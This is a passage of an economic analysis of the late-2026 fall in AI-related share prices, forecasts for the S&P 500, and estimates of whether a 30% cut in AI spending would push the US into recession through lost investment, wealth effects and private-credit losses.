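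Computing capacity is scarce today, whereas much of the fibre-optic cable laid in the boom was unused. This is the best reason to think that AI spending won't fall soon. It isn't conclusive, because Cisco was also short of parts until shortly before its sales collapsed. But Cisco's customers were building networks that few people used, while AI companies are short of computers that their customers would use immediately. AI would repeat Cisco's experience only if the use of computing fell, or at least failed to grow enough to fill the capacity now under construction.

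Chips also wear out or become obsolete much faster than cable or track, so Jim Chanos prefers to compare AI companies with the American shale oil companies of 2014 and 2015. Krugman explains in *Why AI Spending Reminds Jim Chanos of the Fracking Bubble* that a shale well produces far less oil in its second year than in its first, so a company has to keep drilling just to maintain its output. Chanos thinks AI companies must likewise keep buying newer chips to stay competitive. Later companies could use the fibre left over from the earlier boom for many years. A data centre full of old chips would still have its building and power connection, but much less of the original investment would remain useful.

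However, short-lived equipment would also end a glut sooner. Suppose an industry has 25% more capacity than its customers need, demand is flat and the equipment is evenly spread in age. If the equipment lasts five years, companies retire a fifth of it each year, so the surplus disappears after one year without new purchases. If it lasts 25 years, clearing the surplus takes five years. An AI bust could therefore be much shorter than the telecoms bust, but chip makers' sales would fall much further than 30% while it lasted.

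## The fall in AI shares from October 2026 and the forecasts for 2027

The S&P 500 had already fallen into a correction when Eisman gave his warning on 27 November, and AI spending was still rising. The index fell 11.6% between its record close on 6 October and its low on 20 November. By 4 December it had recovered a little over two-fifths of that loss. Investors sold for many reasons, only some of which concerned AI spending. The two main forecasts for the end of 2027 are about 2,200 points apart.

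### How far prices fell

In his 27 November episode, Eisman said the S&P 500 had fallen 11.6%, the Nasdaq Composite (an index with many technology companies) 18.1% and Oracle nearly 70%. The two index figures are correct, but they measure the fall to the low of 20 November, a week before the episode. The table starts from the closes in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026), and the figures for the low come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026).

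| Close | S&P 500 | Change since 6 October | Nasdaq Composite | Change since 6 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 7,819 | – | 27,600 | – |
| 20 November | 6,910 | −11.6% | 22,618 | −18.1% |
| 27 November | 7,297 | −6.7% | 24,130 | −12.6% |
| 2 December | 7,401 | −5.3% | 24,689 | −10.5% |

By the day of the episode, the S&P 500 had recovered more than 40% of its loss. It ended November only about 2.6% lower than it began, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). On 4 December it fell another 1.4% to about 7,302, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026). That is 6.6% below the record.

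Oracle's 70% fall isn't comparable with the other two figures, because 24/7 Wall St. measures it from Oracle's own high rather than from 6 October. The same summary is also wrong to describe both Anthropic and OpenAI shares as trading below their offer prices. Only Anthropic's could be, since OpenAI has not yet gone public.

Most of the correction happened in one week. On 13 November, the S&P 500 was only about 3% below its record. It then fell 8.6% in five trading days, according to *Dear Diary, November 2026 has been brutal* (Ro, 2026).

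### Oracle, CoreWeave and the sell-off of 5 November

Oracle's shares fell almost 9% on 2 November after it filed to raise $20 billion for AI capacity, and CoreWeave's fell 8.6% the same day, Patience reports. Neither company had cut its spending plans. Oracle wanted the money to build more, so its shareholders were reacting to the cost of high AI spending.

Three days later, the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its worst day since April 2025. Nvidia lost 9.3%, AMD 17.3% and CoreWeave another 9.8%. GE Vernova, which helps power data centres, lost 7.5%. The Associated Press' *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) mentions a fear that expensive borrowing would slow data centre construction. It also mentions the Democrats' victories in the 3 November midterm elections, which made it more likely that governments would force builders to pause.

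Both are fears that AI spending will fall short of plan. But the election doesn't explain the timing very well. Investors knew the results on 4 November, and the market had its best day in three months.

### Huang's resignation and Anthropic's listing

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. Two weeks earlier, the New York Times had reported on his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy who may have helped divert Nvidia chips to China. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset. Nvidia's shares fell that week, but the S&P 500 was still close to its record the day after he left, so the resignation alone can't account for the correction.

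The next week was much worse. After the market closed on 17 November, Nvidia reported that its quarterly revenue had doubled, but its shares lost almost 23% over the week. This showed that AI shares can fall sharply even while AI spending is booming.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Thursday 19 November. The company had sold them at $83, and they closed at $97.17, a gain of 17%. The S&P 500 fell 2.0% that day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026) attributes the fall to the prospect of further interest rate rises by the Federal Reserve, while an Associated Press story on ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026), attributes it to worries that the AI boom may be over.

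Thursday's prices fit the interest rate explanation better. All 11 sectors fell, and healthcare, which has little to do with data centres, was one of the two that fell most. Adam Turnquist of the brokerage LPL Financial calculates that 92% of the companies in the index lost value (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic's record IPO*).

Interest rates are partly tied to AI, though. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, warned that day that data centre construction could help overheat the economy. The Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said the build-out was adding to inflation. If investors were selling because they expected the Fed to respond, the problem was too much AI spending rather than too little.

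Friday's fall of 3.7% looks much more like a loss of confidence in AI. Technology shares fell 7.1%, while consumer staples rose. The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds dropped from 5.05% to as low as 4.91%, so rising rates can't explain that day's losses. Nvidia fell 14% after reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, was examining its accounting. President Trump also threatened a "tremendous tax" on US companies that build data centres abroad.

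Borrowing became harder for some AI companies. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had to offer a yield of 8.3% to sell $32 billion of debt, according to *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That was more than three percentage points above the government's rate. The government's rate had fallen since shares peaked in October, so lenders were evidently worried about this kind of borrower in particular. The technology analyst Luke Lango concluded that weaker companies such as CoreWeave would struggle to raise money.

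Anthropic's listing coincided with the sell-off but probably didn't cause it. The S&P 500 had fallen for five days in a row before Anthropic's shares began trading, and investors bought them eagerly. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote on 20 November that the company was on pace for "one of the most embarrassing IPOs in history". Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound* (2026) reports that the shares were below $83 four days later. But by 4 December they were about 45% above that price, so Marcus's prediction looked at least premature.

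### Huang's return

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November, and the company's shares rose 31.5%. This was their largest one-day percentage gain since May 2003, according to The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Oracle rose 12%, which would have reduced a 70% loss to about 66%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026) puts Nvidia's market value after the jump at close to $4 trillion, still about a third below its value of close to $6 trillion on 6 October.

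Despite the rebound, Nvidia fell more than 3% on 2 December after lawmakers said they were not convinced by Huang's explanations. The portfolio manager Jed Ellerbroek said in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) that investors had "decided to give Jensen a pass", but lawmakers and regulators had not. Nvidia also led the fall on 4 December, when technology shares lost 3.8% and healthcare shares gained 1.6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026).

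### Whether investors were pricing in lower spending

A correction can happen without a fall in AI spending, as it did in the autumn. The hyperscalers had just reported another large rise in spending, and Ro notes that analysts were still raising their forecasts for the S&P 500's earnings. If expected earnings did not fall, the whole 11.6% drop came from a lower earnings multiple.

A lower multiple can still reflect a fear of spending cuts. Lichtenberg reports that Reuters listed slower data centre expansion among the worries behind the fall of 20 November. Maximilian Bong-Maurer, a strategist at Allianz, also blamed "concerns around data-center spending and inflation" and saw no deterioration in companies' actual business.

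The fall is also about the size that a slowdown in AI investment could justify. In September Goldman Sachs estimated that such a slowdown would lower the index's earnings by about 10%. If the price-to-earnings ratio stayed the same, share prices would fall by the same percentage, so an investor who was certain of a slowdown could have justified most of the drop. An investor who saw a 30% chance of a 39% crash and a 70% chance of no loss could have justified it too, since the expected loss is about 11.7% (0.3 × 39%). Prices alone therefore can't show which view the sellers held.

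The rebound is evidence that worries other than AI spending mattered a great deal. No hyperscaler announced a bigger budget over the weekend before Huang's return, yet the S&P 500 regained more than a third of its losses in a day. Eisman could reply that Nvidia finances its own customers, so Huang's return made future chip orders more likely. CoreWeave's 22% gain that day fits this view, since Nvidia owns part of it. Intel's 16% gain is harder to explain this way and looks more like general relief.

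Investors also didn't behave as if they expected a moderate, well-judged slowdown. In September, chip shares had fallen on a call for slower AI development while several hyperscalers gained. In November, Alphabet and Meta rose more than 6% on the day chip shares recovered. Any investors who were pricing in lower spending seem to have feared that customers or lenders would force the cuts, which would hurt both the hyperscalers and their suppliers.

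There are good reasons to distrust any simple explanation of the fall. Ro's diary of the month includes outages at Microsoft, Apple, several large banks and United Airlines, a nationwide halt to air traffic, and a viral rumour of a 90-day blackout. Ro also admits struggling to remember why the S&P 500 fell 14% in the winter of 2015–16. Most plausibly, doubts about how companies would pay for the build-out had already weakened AI shares, and the trouble at Nvidia and the prospect of higher interest rates then turned a decline into a correction.

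Some of the loss that Eisman warned about may therefore have happened already, though the recovery since 20 November has undone part of it.

### Forecasts for the index

The table compares the forecasts with the index's level of about 7,302 on 4 December. Capital Economics' figure follows from its forecast that the index will be 17% below its peak. The lowest figure is based on the assumption that the 30% fall starts from about 7,640, the index's level in late October.

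| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Horizon | Level of the S&P 500 | Change from 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 17 November | End of 2027 | 8,700 | +19% |
| UBS | About 20 November | "Months ahead" | Above 7,819 | More than +7% |
| Capital Economics | 8 November | End of 2027 | About 6,500 | −11% |
| Unnamed investment firm | 24 October | None given | About 5,350 if AI shares "go bust" | −27% |

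Goldman's strategists expect rising earnings to lift the index. Their target implied a gain of 17% when they published it, two days before the worst of the selling. By their count, the earnings multiple had already fallen by 19%, so prices can rise with earnings even if investors don't become more optimistic.

Capital Economics expects AI investment to slow, and its senior markets economist, James Reilly, wrote on 20 November that the falls in technology shares and the S&P 500 "have further to run". Reilly also thought the success of Anthropic's listing showed that AI companies "no longer move as one". Eisman drew a similar conclusion from Huang's resignation, and Anthropic's rise since then supports it.

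Capital Economics' forecast of 6,500 for the index at the end of 2027 is only about 14 times the $460 a share that Goldman expects companies to earn in 2028. Capital Economics must therefore expect earnings well below Goldman's forecast, a much more pessimistic market, or some of each.

There is some reason to doubt forecasts that rely on earnings growth, because analysts have overestimated it in the past. *'Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999'* (Lichtenberg, June 2026) reports a calculation by Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management. He found that since 1985 analysts have predicted average earnings growth of about 13% a year for S&P 500 companies, but actual growth has been about 7%. The same gap over two years would leave earnings about 10% below forecast. Goldman has partly allowed for this, because its 2028 figure is 8% below the average analyst's.

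Goldman's own research also contains a good argument for the pessimists. Its strategists estimate that the AI investment boom has raised the index's earnings to 25% above their trend. A return to trend would lower earnings by 20%, twice the loss in the bank's September scenario.

UBS's position is between the two. On the day of the October record, Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, its global head of equities, expressed "strong conviction in the AI growth story" but warned that fewer shares were driving the market's gains. The bank has since lowered its view of global shares from "Attractive" to "Neutral". Its head of US equities, David Lefkowitz, still expects new highs in the coming months, though he thinks AI revenue will have to grow quickly to keep investors' confidence.

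Past corrections support both sides. Chris Larkin of the brokerage E*Trade says only five of the 15 corrections from record highs since 1983 became bear markets. Turnquist looked at nearly 300 occasions since 1928 when the index fell below its average over the previous 200 trading days, as it did on 19 November. It typically climbed back above that average within four days. But when share prices had been swinging widely beforehand, as they had this autumn, the index fell at least another 10% in 60% of cases. A 10% fall from the 19 November close would take it to about 6,460, near Capital Economics' forecast.

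The warning of a 30% drop is the hardest to assess. 24/7 Wall St.'s *An investment firm warns the S&P 500 faces a 30% drop* (2026) repeats a social media post by Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Neither the article nor the post names the firm or gives its reasoning. If AI shares make up 60% of the index and other shares stay flat, AI shares would have to lose half their value for the index to fall 30%. With Bianco's figure of 49%, they would have to lose about 61%. The firm was describing what a collapse would do, and the post gives no estimate of how likely one is.

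Kalshi's post was a news item, so it doesn't show that anyone was betting on a 30% fall. The Polymarket odds on an AI bust are from before the autumn and aren't about the level of the S&P 500. But one event that could count towards that bet, a 50% fall in Nvidia's shares from their peak, came fairly close, with the shares down more than 40% on 20 November.

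## Whether a fall in AI spending would cause a recession

A 30% cut in AI spending probably wouldn't cause a US recession by itself. Foreign factories make most of the equipment, so the cut would lower US output by only about 0.2%. The International Monetary Fund expects the economy to grow by 2.3% in 2027. A stock market crash would do more damage, because Americans have been spending more as their shares have risen. But a recession would probably require a crash about as bad as the one after 2000, or businesses outside AI losing access to credit.

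### How OpenAI's failure could lead to a recession

Eisman's claim of 9 November, that OpenAI's demise "would push the US into an immediate recession", depends on a chain of events:

1. OpenAI runs out of money and stops paying for computing.
2. The hyperscalers lose a large customer, begin to doubt the others, and cancel or postpone data centres.
3. Chip makers and builders lose orders and lay off workers.
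4. Share prices fall, and households that own shares spend less.
5. Private credit and private equity funds lose money on AI and stop financing other businesses.
6. US output falls for long enough to count as a recession.

Lange quotes Eisman on two of the steps in the argument, the cut in capital spending and the trouble in private credit and private equity.

The committee of economists that dates US recessions looks for a significant fall in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. If growth slowed from 2.3% to 1%, some people would lose their jobs, but the committee would not normally call the slowdown a recession.

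OpenAI is too small to cause a recession directly. Its revenue and operating loss last quarter imply that it spends about $94 billion a year, less than 0.3% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Whether there is a recession would therefore depend on how other companies, investors and lenders react.

The word "immediate" also makes the claim harder to defend. Hyperscalers would finish many of the data centres they had started, and Nvidia's sales would probably take at least two quarters to fall. Only share prices and lending can change within days, so an immediate recession would have to start with one of those.

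### What data centres add to US output

To calculate GDP, statisticians add up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtract imports, because other countries produced them. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $75 million on imported equipment. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $75 million, so GDP rises by only $25 million.

Early estimates of AI's importance left out this subtraction. In October, Fortune (2025) reported a calculation by Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. Investment in information-processing equipment and software was only 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025, but it accounted for 92% of GDP growth. Furman cautioned that the economy would probably still have grown without the AI boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been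 lower.

His latest estimate is much smaller. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the United States with and without the data centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data centre spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imports accounted for about 1 percentage point of that. The boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) attributes more growth to AI investment, 0.4 percentage points in 2025 alone, but that is also a small part of the total.

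Furman estimates that the whole AI buildout costs about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, and assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes to imports. On those figures, a 30% cut would remove $252 billion of spending but only $63 billion of US production, or 0.2% of GDP. Even if companies stopped building, the direct loss would be $210 billion, or 0.6% of GDP.

The table applies the same method to the three possible meanings of a 30% fall. It assumes planned growth of 37% in 2027, the rate implied by Fitzgerald's forecast for the four largest hyperscalers.

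| Meaning of a 30% fall | Spending in 2027 | Effect on GDP compared with 2026 spending | Effect on GDP compared with planned spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% below 2026 spending | $588bn | −0.2% | −0.4% |
| 30% below planned spending | $806bn | about zero | −0.3% |
| Growth rate 30% lower | $1,058bn | +0.2% | −0.1% |

The last column is the better guide to the risk of recession, because economists' growth forecasts already include some of the planned increase. But none of these losses is close to 2.3%.

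The loss also depends on what companies stop buying. Furman assumes that imports supply close to 90% of the computers but only about 10% of the construction. Cancelling $10 billion of servers would therefore reduce US output by about $1 billion, while cancelling $10 billion of construction would reduce it by about $9 billion. Since companies can postpone buying servers most easily, an early cut would mainly hurt the countries that make them. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) lists South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand among the countries whose growth has benefited from selling AI hardware.

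The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* calls the import share of AI spending an open question. Furman thinks it could be higher than 75%, which would make the loss to GDP smaller. If it were only 50%, a 30% cut would reduce GDP by about 0.4% instead of 0.2%.

### How much less shareholders would spend

Shares make up nearly 40% of American households' gross wealth, compared with 15% in France, according to *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* (Bigot and Espic, 2026), published by the French central bank. When share prices rise, shareholders feel richer, can borrow more easily and see less need to save, so they spend more. Economists call this the wealth effect.

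The usual estimate is that households spend about 2 cents less a year for every dollar they lose on shares. Bigot and Espic estimate 2.7 cents, according to the economist Menzie Chinn's *An AI Boom Reversal* (Econbrowser, 2026).

To estimate the loss of output, we need to know how much households have invested in shares. *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, by Bivens, bases the estimated $10 trillion loss on a fall in the market's price-to-earnings ratio from 40 to 30. That is a 25% fall, which implies that households own about $40 trillion of shares. The ratio used here is far above the market's multiple of expected earnings, presumably because it uses average earnings over many years.

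| Fall in share prices | Households' loss | Lost spending at 2 cents per dollar | Lost spending at 2.7 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4tn | $80bn (0.2% of GDP) | $108bn (0.3%) |
| 20% | $8tn | $160bn (0.5%) | $216bn (0.6%) |
| 47.5%, as after 2000 | $19tn | $380bn (1.1%) | $513bn (1.5%) |

If the market fell 20% and AI spending dropped 30% below its 2026 level, the combined loss would be about 1.1% of GDP, using the higher estimate for the wealth effect. That would reduce growth in 2027 from 2.3% to about 1.2%, which would be weak but not a recession.

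At 2.3% a year, the economy grows by just under 0.6% in a quarter, so GDP would shrink by about 0.5% if the whole loss arrived in a single quarter. The loss would more likely spread over a year or two, because households usually take longer than a quarter to change their habits and companies would take months to wind down construction.

The autumn sell-off was too small to test this. In early November, Chinn considered what would happen if share prices didn't recover and household wealth fell by $3 trillion. If households cut spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar of wealth lost, they would spend $81 billion less, about a third of 1% of their total spending. Consumption had grown 2.5% over the previous year, so Chinn concluded that this effect alone wouldn't turn GDP growth negative. But he added that a disorderly fall would also create uncertainty, which discourages spending, so he didn't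 know what the overall effect would be.

Economists disagree about how much of recent growth came from rising share prices. Bigot and Espic estimate that household wealth accounted for about half of the 2.1% growth in consumption in 2025. Since consumption is nearly 70% of US GDP, that is about 0.7 percentage points of economic growth. The French statistics office Insee (2026) puts the contribution from wealth effects at only 0.1 points. The estimates may differ partly because Insee was discussing gains due to AI, while Bigot and Espic counted all household wealth.

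If Bigot and Espic are right, even a flat stock market would slow the economy, because it would remove much of the extra spending growth that has come from rising wealth.

### The low saving rate

The wealth effect is more worrying because, as Eisman points out, households save less than four cents of every dollar. Households that save little are less able to keep spending after a job loss. Those that stopped saving because their shares were rising in value may also start again if the market falls.

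A small change in the saving rate has a large effect on total spending. If households raised their saving rate from 4% to 6%, they would spend 94 cents of each dollar of income instead of 96, a drop of about 2%. That would lower GDP by about 1.5%, as much as the wealth effect of a 47.5% fall in the stock market. This loss isn't additional to the wealth effect, because when households spend less of their income in response to a fall in wealth, their saving rate rises.

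The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark a global recession* makes a similar argument. Americans save less than they did before the pandemic, though more than during the subprime boom. The Economist calculates that a market fall comparable to the dot-com bust would reduce consumer spending by 1.6% of GDP, enough to push an already weak economy into recession. That is close to the 1.5% in the table. Together with the direct loss from lower AI spending, it would leave the economy with almost no growth, and a modest further shock could start a recession.

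However, the average saving rate doesn't show how much households differ. The richest households own most of the shares and can usually keep spending after a loss, while many of those with no savings own few shares. A market fall would affect these poorer households mainly through job losses.

### How losses could spread through lenders

A credit crisis could do far more damage than the wealth effect. Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, said on NPR (2025) that unemployment rose by a couple of percentage points after the internet bubble burst, but by more than five points after the housing bubble burst and shut down global credit markets.

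Private credit funds could spread losses because many of them borrow from banks. A hypothetical fund might have $10 billion of loans, half financed by investors and half by banks. If AI borrowers default and the fund loses $1 billion, the investors' share falls to $4 billion. To keep its bank debt no larger than its investors' money, the fund has to repay the banks $1 billion, which it can raise only by selling loans or refusing to renew them. Its lending falls by $2 billion in total, and some of the borrowers it turns away may be companies outside AI.

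Bonds work differently, because a bondholder can't usually demand early repayment. But if investors lose money on AI bonds, they may ask for higher interest from other companies too. On 8 November, Krugman (2026) noted in *After the Bubble Bursts* that the cost of insuring AI companies' bonds against default had soared. The danger is greatest at Oracle, the neoclouds and the companies that build data centres to lease them out. Oracle had $100 billion of debt, according to a summary of a November 2025 Wall Street Journal article published by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a research centre at a Mexican university.

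There are good reasons to expect a milder downturn than in 2008. Americans owed more than $10 trillion on their homes before that crisis, while the entire private credit market is worth about $1.8 trillion, and only part of that has gone to AI. Bivens also points out that half the wealth lost in 2008 was in housing, and that people cut spending at least twice as much for each dollar lost on a home as for each dollar lost on shares. Bivens found the financing of the AI boom much less fragile than that of the housing bubble, though companies have borrowed a great deal since that assessment.

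Eisman knows the 2008 crisis well, and he may be right that private credit has become the weak point. But published figures don't show how much private credit funds have lent to AI companies, or how much of that lending banks have financed, so his fear of an "immediate recession" is reasonable but can't be checked.

### Official forecasts and other estimates

The IMF treats an AI bust as a risk to growth rather than its main forecast. In January 2026 it warned that disappointment about AI's productivity could reduce investment and cause an "abrupt financial market correction", according to PYMNTS's *IMF Sees Threat to World Economy if AI Falls Short*. The IMF also described a better outcome in which AI would add 0.3 percentage points to global growth in 2026. Financial News (2026) reports that the IMF then expected the US economy to grow by 2.6% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

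By October the IMF expected US growth of 2.3% in both years. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reports that this forecast assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate. The IMF therefore thinks the United States can grow faster in 2027 than it predicted in January, despite a slowdown in AI. This supports Eisman's hope in December that a moderate slowdown would be harmless, though the IMF may be assuming a smaller slowdown than his 10% to 30%.

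The adverse scenario in the IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) concerns commodity and bond markets. An AI bust during that scenario would be more dangerous than one in a calm year. Lawder reports that strong AI investment has been offsetting the energy shock from the war in the Middle East, so a bust would remove that support from the world economy while oil was still expensive.

The table compares the published estimates of what a bust would cost the United States.

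| Source | Assumed shock | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Furman | The data centre boom ends and the gains in AI shares disappear | 0.5 points of growth in the first year, 0.25 in the second |
| Bivens | Households lose $10tn on shares | 0.65% of GDP |
| Wall Street Journal, summarised by Observatorio Global UDLAP | Share prices fall 20% to 30% | Up to 1.5 points of growth |
| Wall Street Journal, summarised by Observatorio Global UDLAP | AI investment slows | A further 0.5 to 1 point |
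| The Economist | Share prices fall as in the dot-com bust | 1.6% of GDP |

A fall in AI spending could turn 2.3% growth into a recession only if the larger estimates of its effect are right. The Wall Street Journal's estimates of two effects add up to as much as 2.5 percentage points of lost growth, but its figure for lower investment looks high if most of the equipment is imported.

### Krugman, Bernstein, Furman and Kedrosky

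Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate in economics, disagrees with Furman about the consequences of a bust. He wrote on 8 November that a burst AI bubble "will almost surely cause a recession", probably a worse one than the slump after the 1990s technology boom. He also expects unemployment to stay high for years. A day later, Furman published his simulation, in which a bust causes "nothing resembling a recession".

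They discussed the boom with Bernstein on 12 November, and Krugman (2026) published the transcript in *bubbel trubbel*. All three were less certain that AI is a bubble than Krugman was in his article about what would follow if one burst. Bernstein called it "probably a bubble", because the companies' spending far exceeds any plausible estimate of their earnings. He has become more worried since October 2025, as companies that used to spend their own cash have begun to borrow.

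Furman said his view changes from day to day. He agrees with Eisman that customers can easily switch between AI models. But he called Tesla's shares a bubble in April 2017, and they have since risen about 2,000%. Krugman was also unsure, partly because he didn't see the public enthusiasm of the late 1990s, when bars showed financial news instead of sports.

Someone could accept Krugman's view of what a bust would do and still think a recession unlikely. If a bust would cause a recession 90% of the time, Eisman's 30% chance for his bear case implies about a one-in-three chance of a bust.

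Furman's result is more open to challenge, because the Fed's model treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse. Losses can bankrupt a lender, and gains have no equally sudden opposite effect. Furman warns that it is "just one model, not the definitive truth". History supports Krugman on this point, because the internet bust raised unemployment far more than the 0.3 percentage points by which Furman thinks the AI boom has lowered it. But the 2001 recession had other causes too, and two busts are a small sample. Bernstein's statement on NPR that a burst bubble "could" trigger a recession fits the evidence better than Krugman's "almost surely".

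Paul Kedrosky seems to expect something worse. In *Talking a Spectacular AI-Fueled Stock Market Crash*, Boston University economist Larry Kotlikoff (2026) introduces Kedrosky as sharing his fears, including that AI could create the "Greatest Recession of 2027". The phrase is Kotlikoff's, and he doesn't estimate the lost output. A recession worse than the one after 2008 would almost certainly require a collapse in lending, because neither the lost building work nor the wealth effect is large enough to cause one.

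Business leaders also disagree. *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report of 25 November that a bust would be "a painful hit" but that its size was still in dispute.

### What the Federal Reserve and Congress could do

The Federal Reserve would respond to a bust mainly by cutting interest rates. Furman's simulation already includes these cuts, because it assumes the Fed reacts to output and inflation in its usual way. If the Fed felt unable to cut, the loss would be larger than Furman's estimate.

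Lower interest rates would help industries that have struggled during the AI boom. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, construction spending on factories fell 22%, and spending on offices and warehouses fell 13%. High rates are probably part of the reason, so cheaper loans could revive some of this work and employ builders who had left data centre sites. But rate cuts take time to work, and cheaper loans don't guarantee that companies will want new offices. In 2001 the Federal Reserve cut its main rate from 6.5% to 1.75%, and the country still had a recession.

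Inflation is the main obstacle because it is already 3.7%, well above the Fed's 2% target. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the IMF doesn't expect US core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, to return to 2% until mid-2028.

An AI bust would ease inflation somewhat, because companies and households would buy less. Furman thinks the boom has added demand to an economy that already had full employment, and that interest rates are higher as a result. The Fed would therefore have more room to cut rates after a bust than today's inflation rate suggests. It would have much less room if oil prices jumped at the same time. According to Xinhua, the IMF warns that oil stocks are falling towards levels that could cause sharp price rises. Xinhua also reports that the IMF's forecast assumes the Strait of Hormuz, an important route for Gulf oil,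 will reopen in March 2027.

Congress could cut taxes, send money to households or pay for public works. To replace 1% of GDP, it would need to create about $336 billion of spending, which means sending out more than that because people save part of what they receive. Unemployment benefits would rise automatically, but the rest would need new laws and more borrowing. Rising bond yields are already a problem, as the IMF's Athanasios Vamvakidis warned in October. Krugman expects the response to be too weak to prevent a painful recession.
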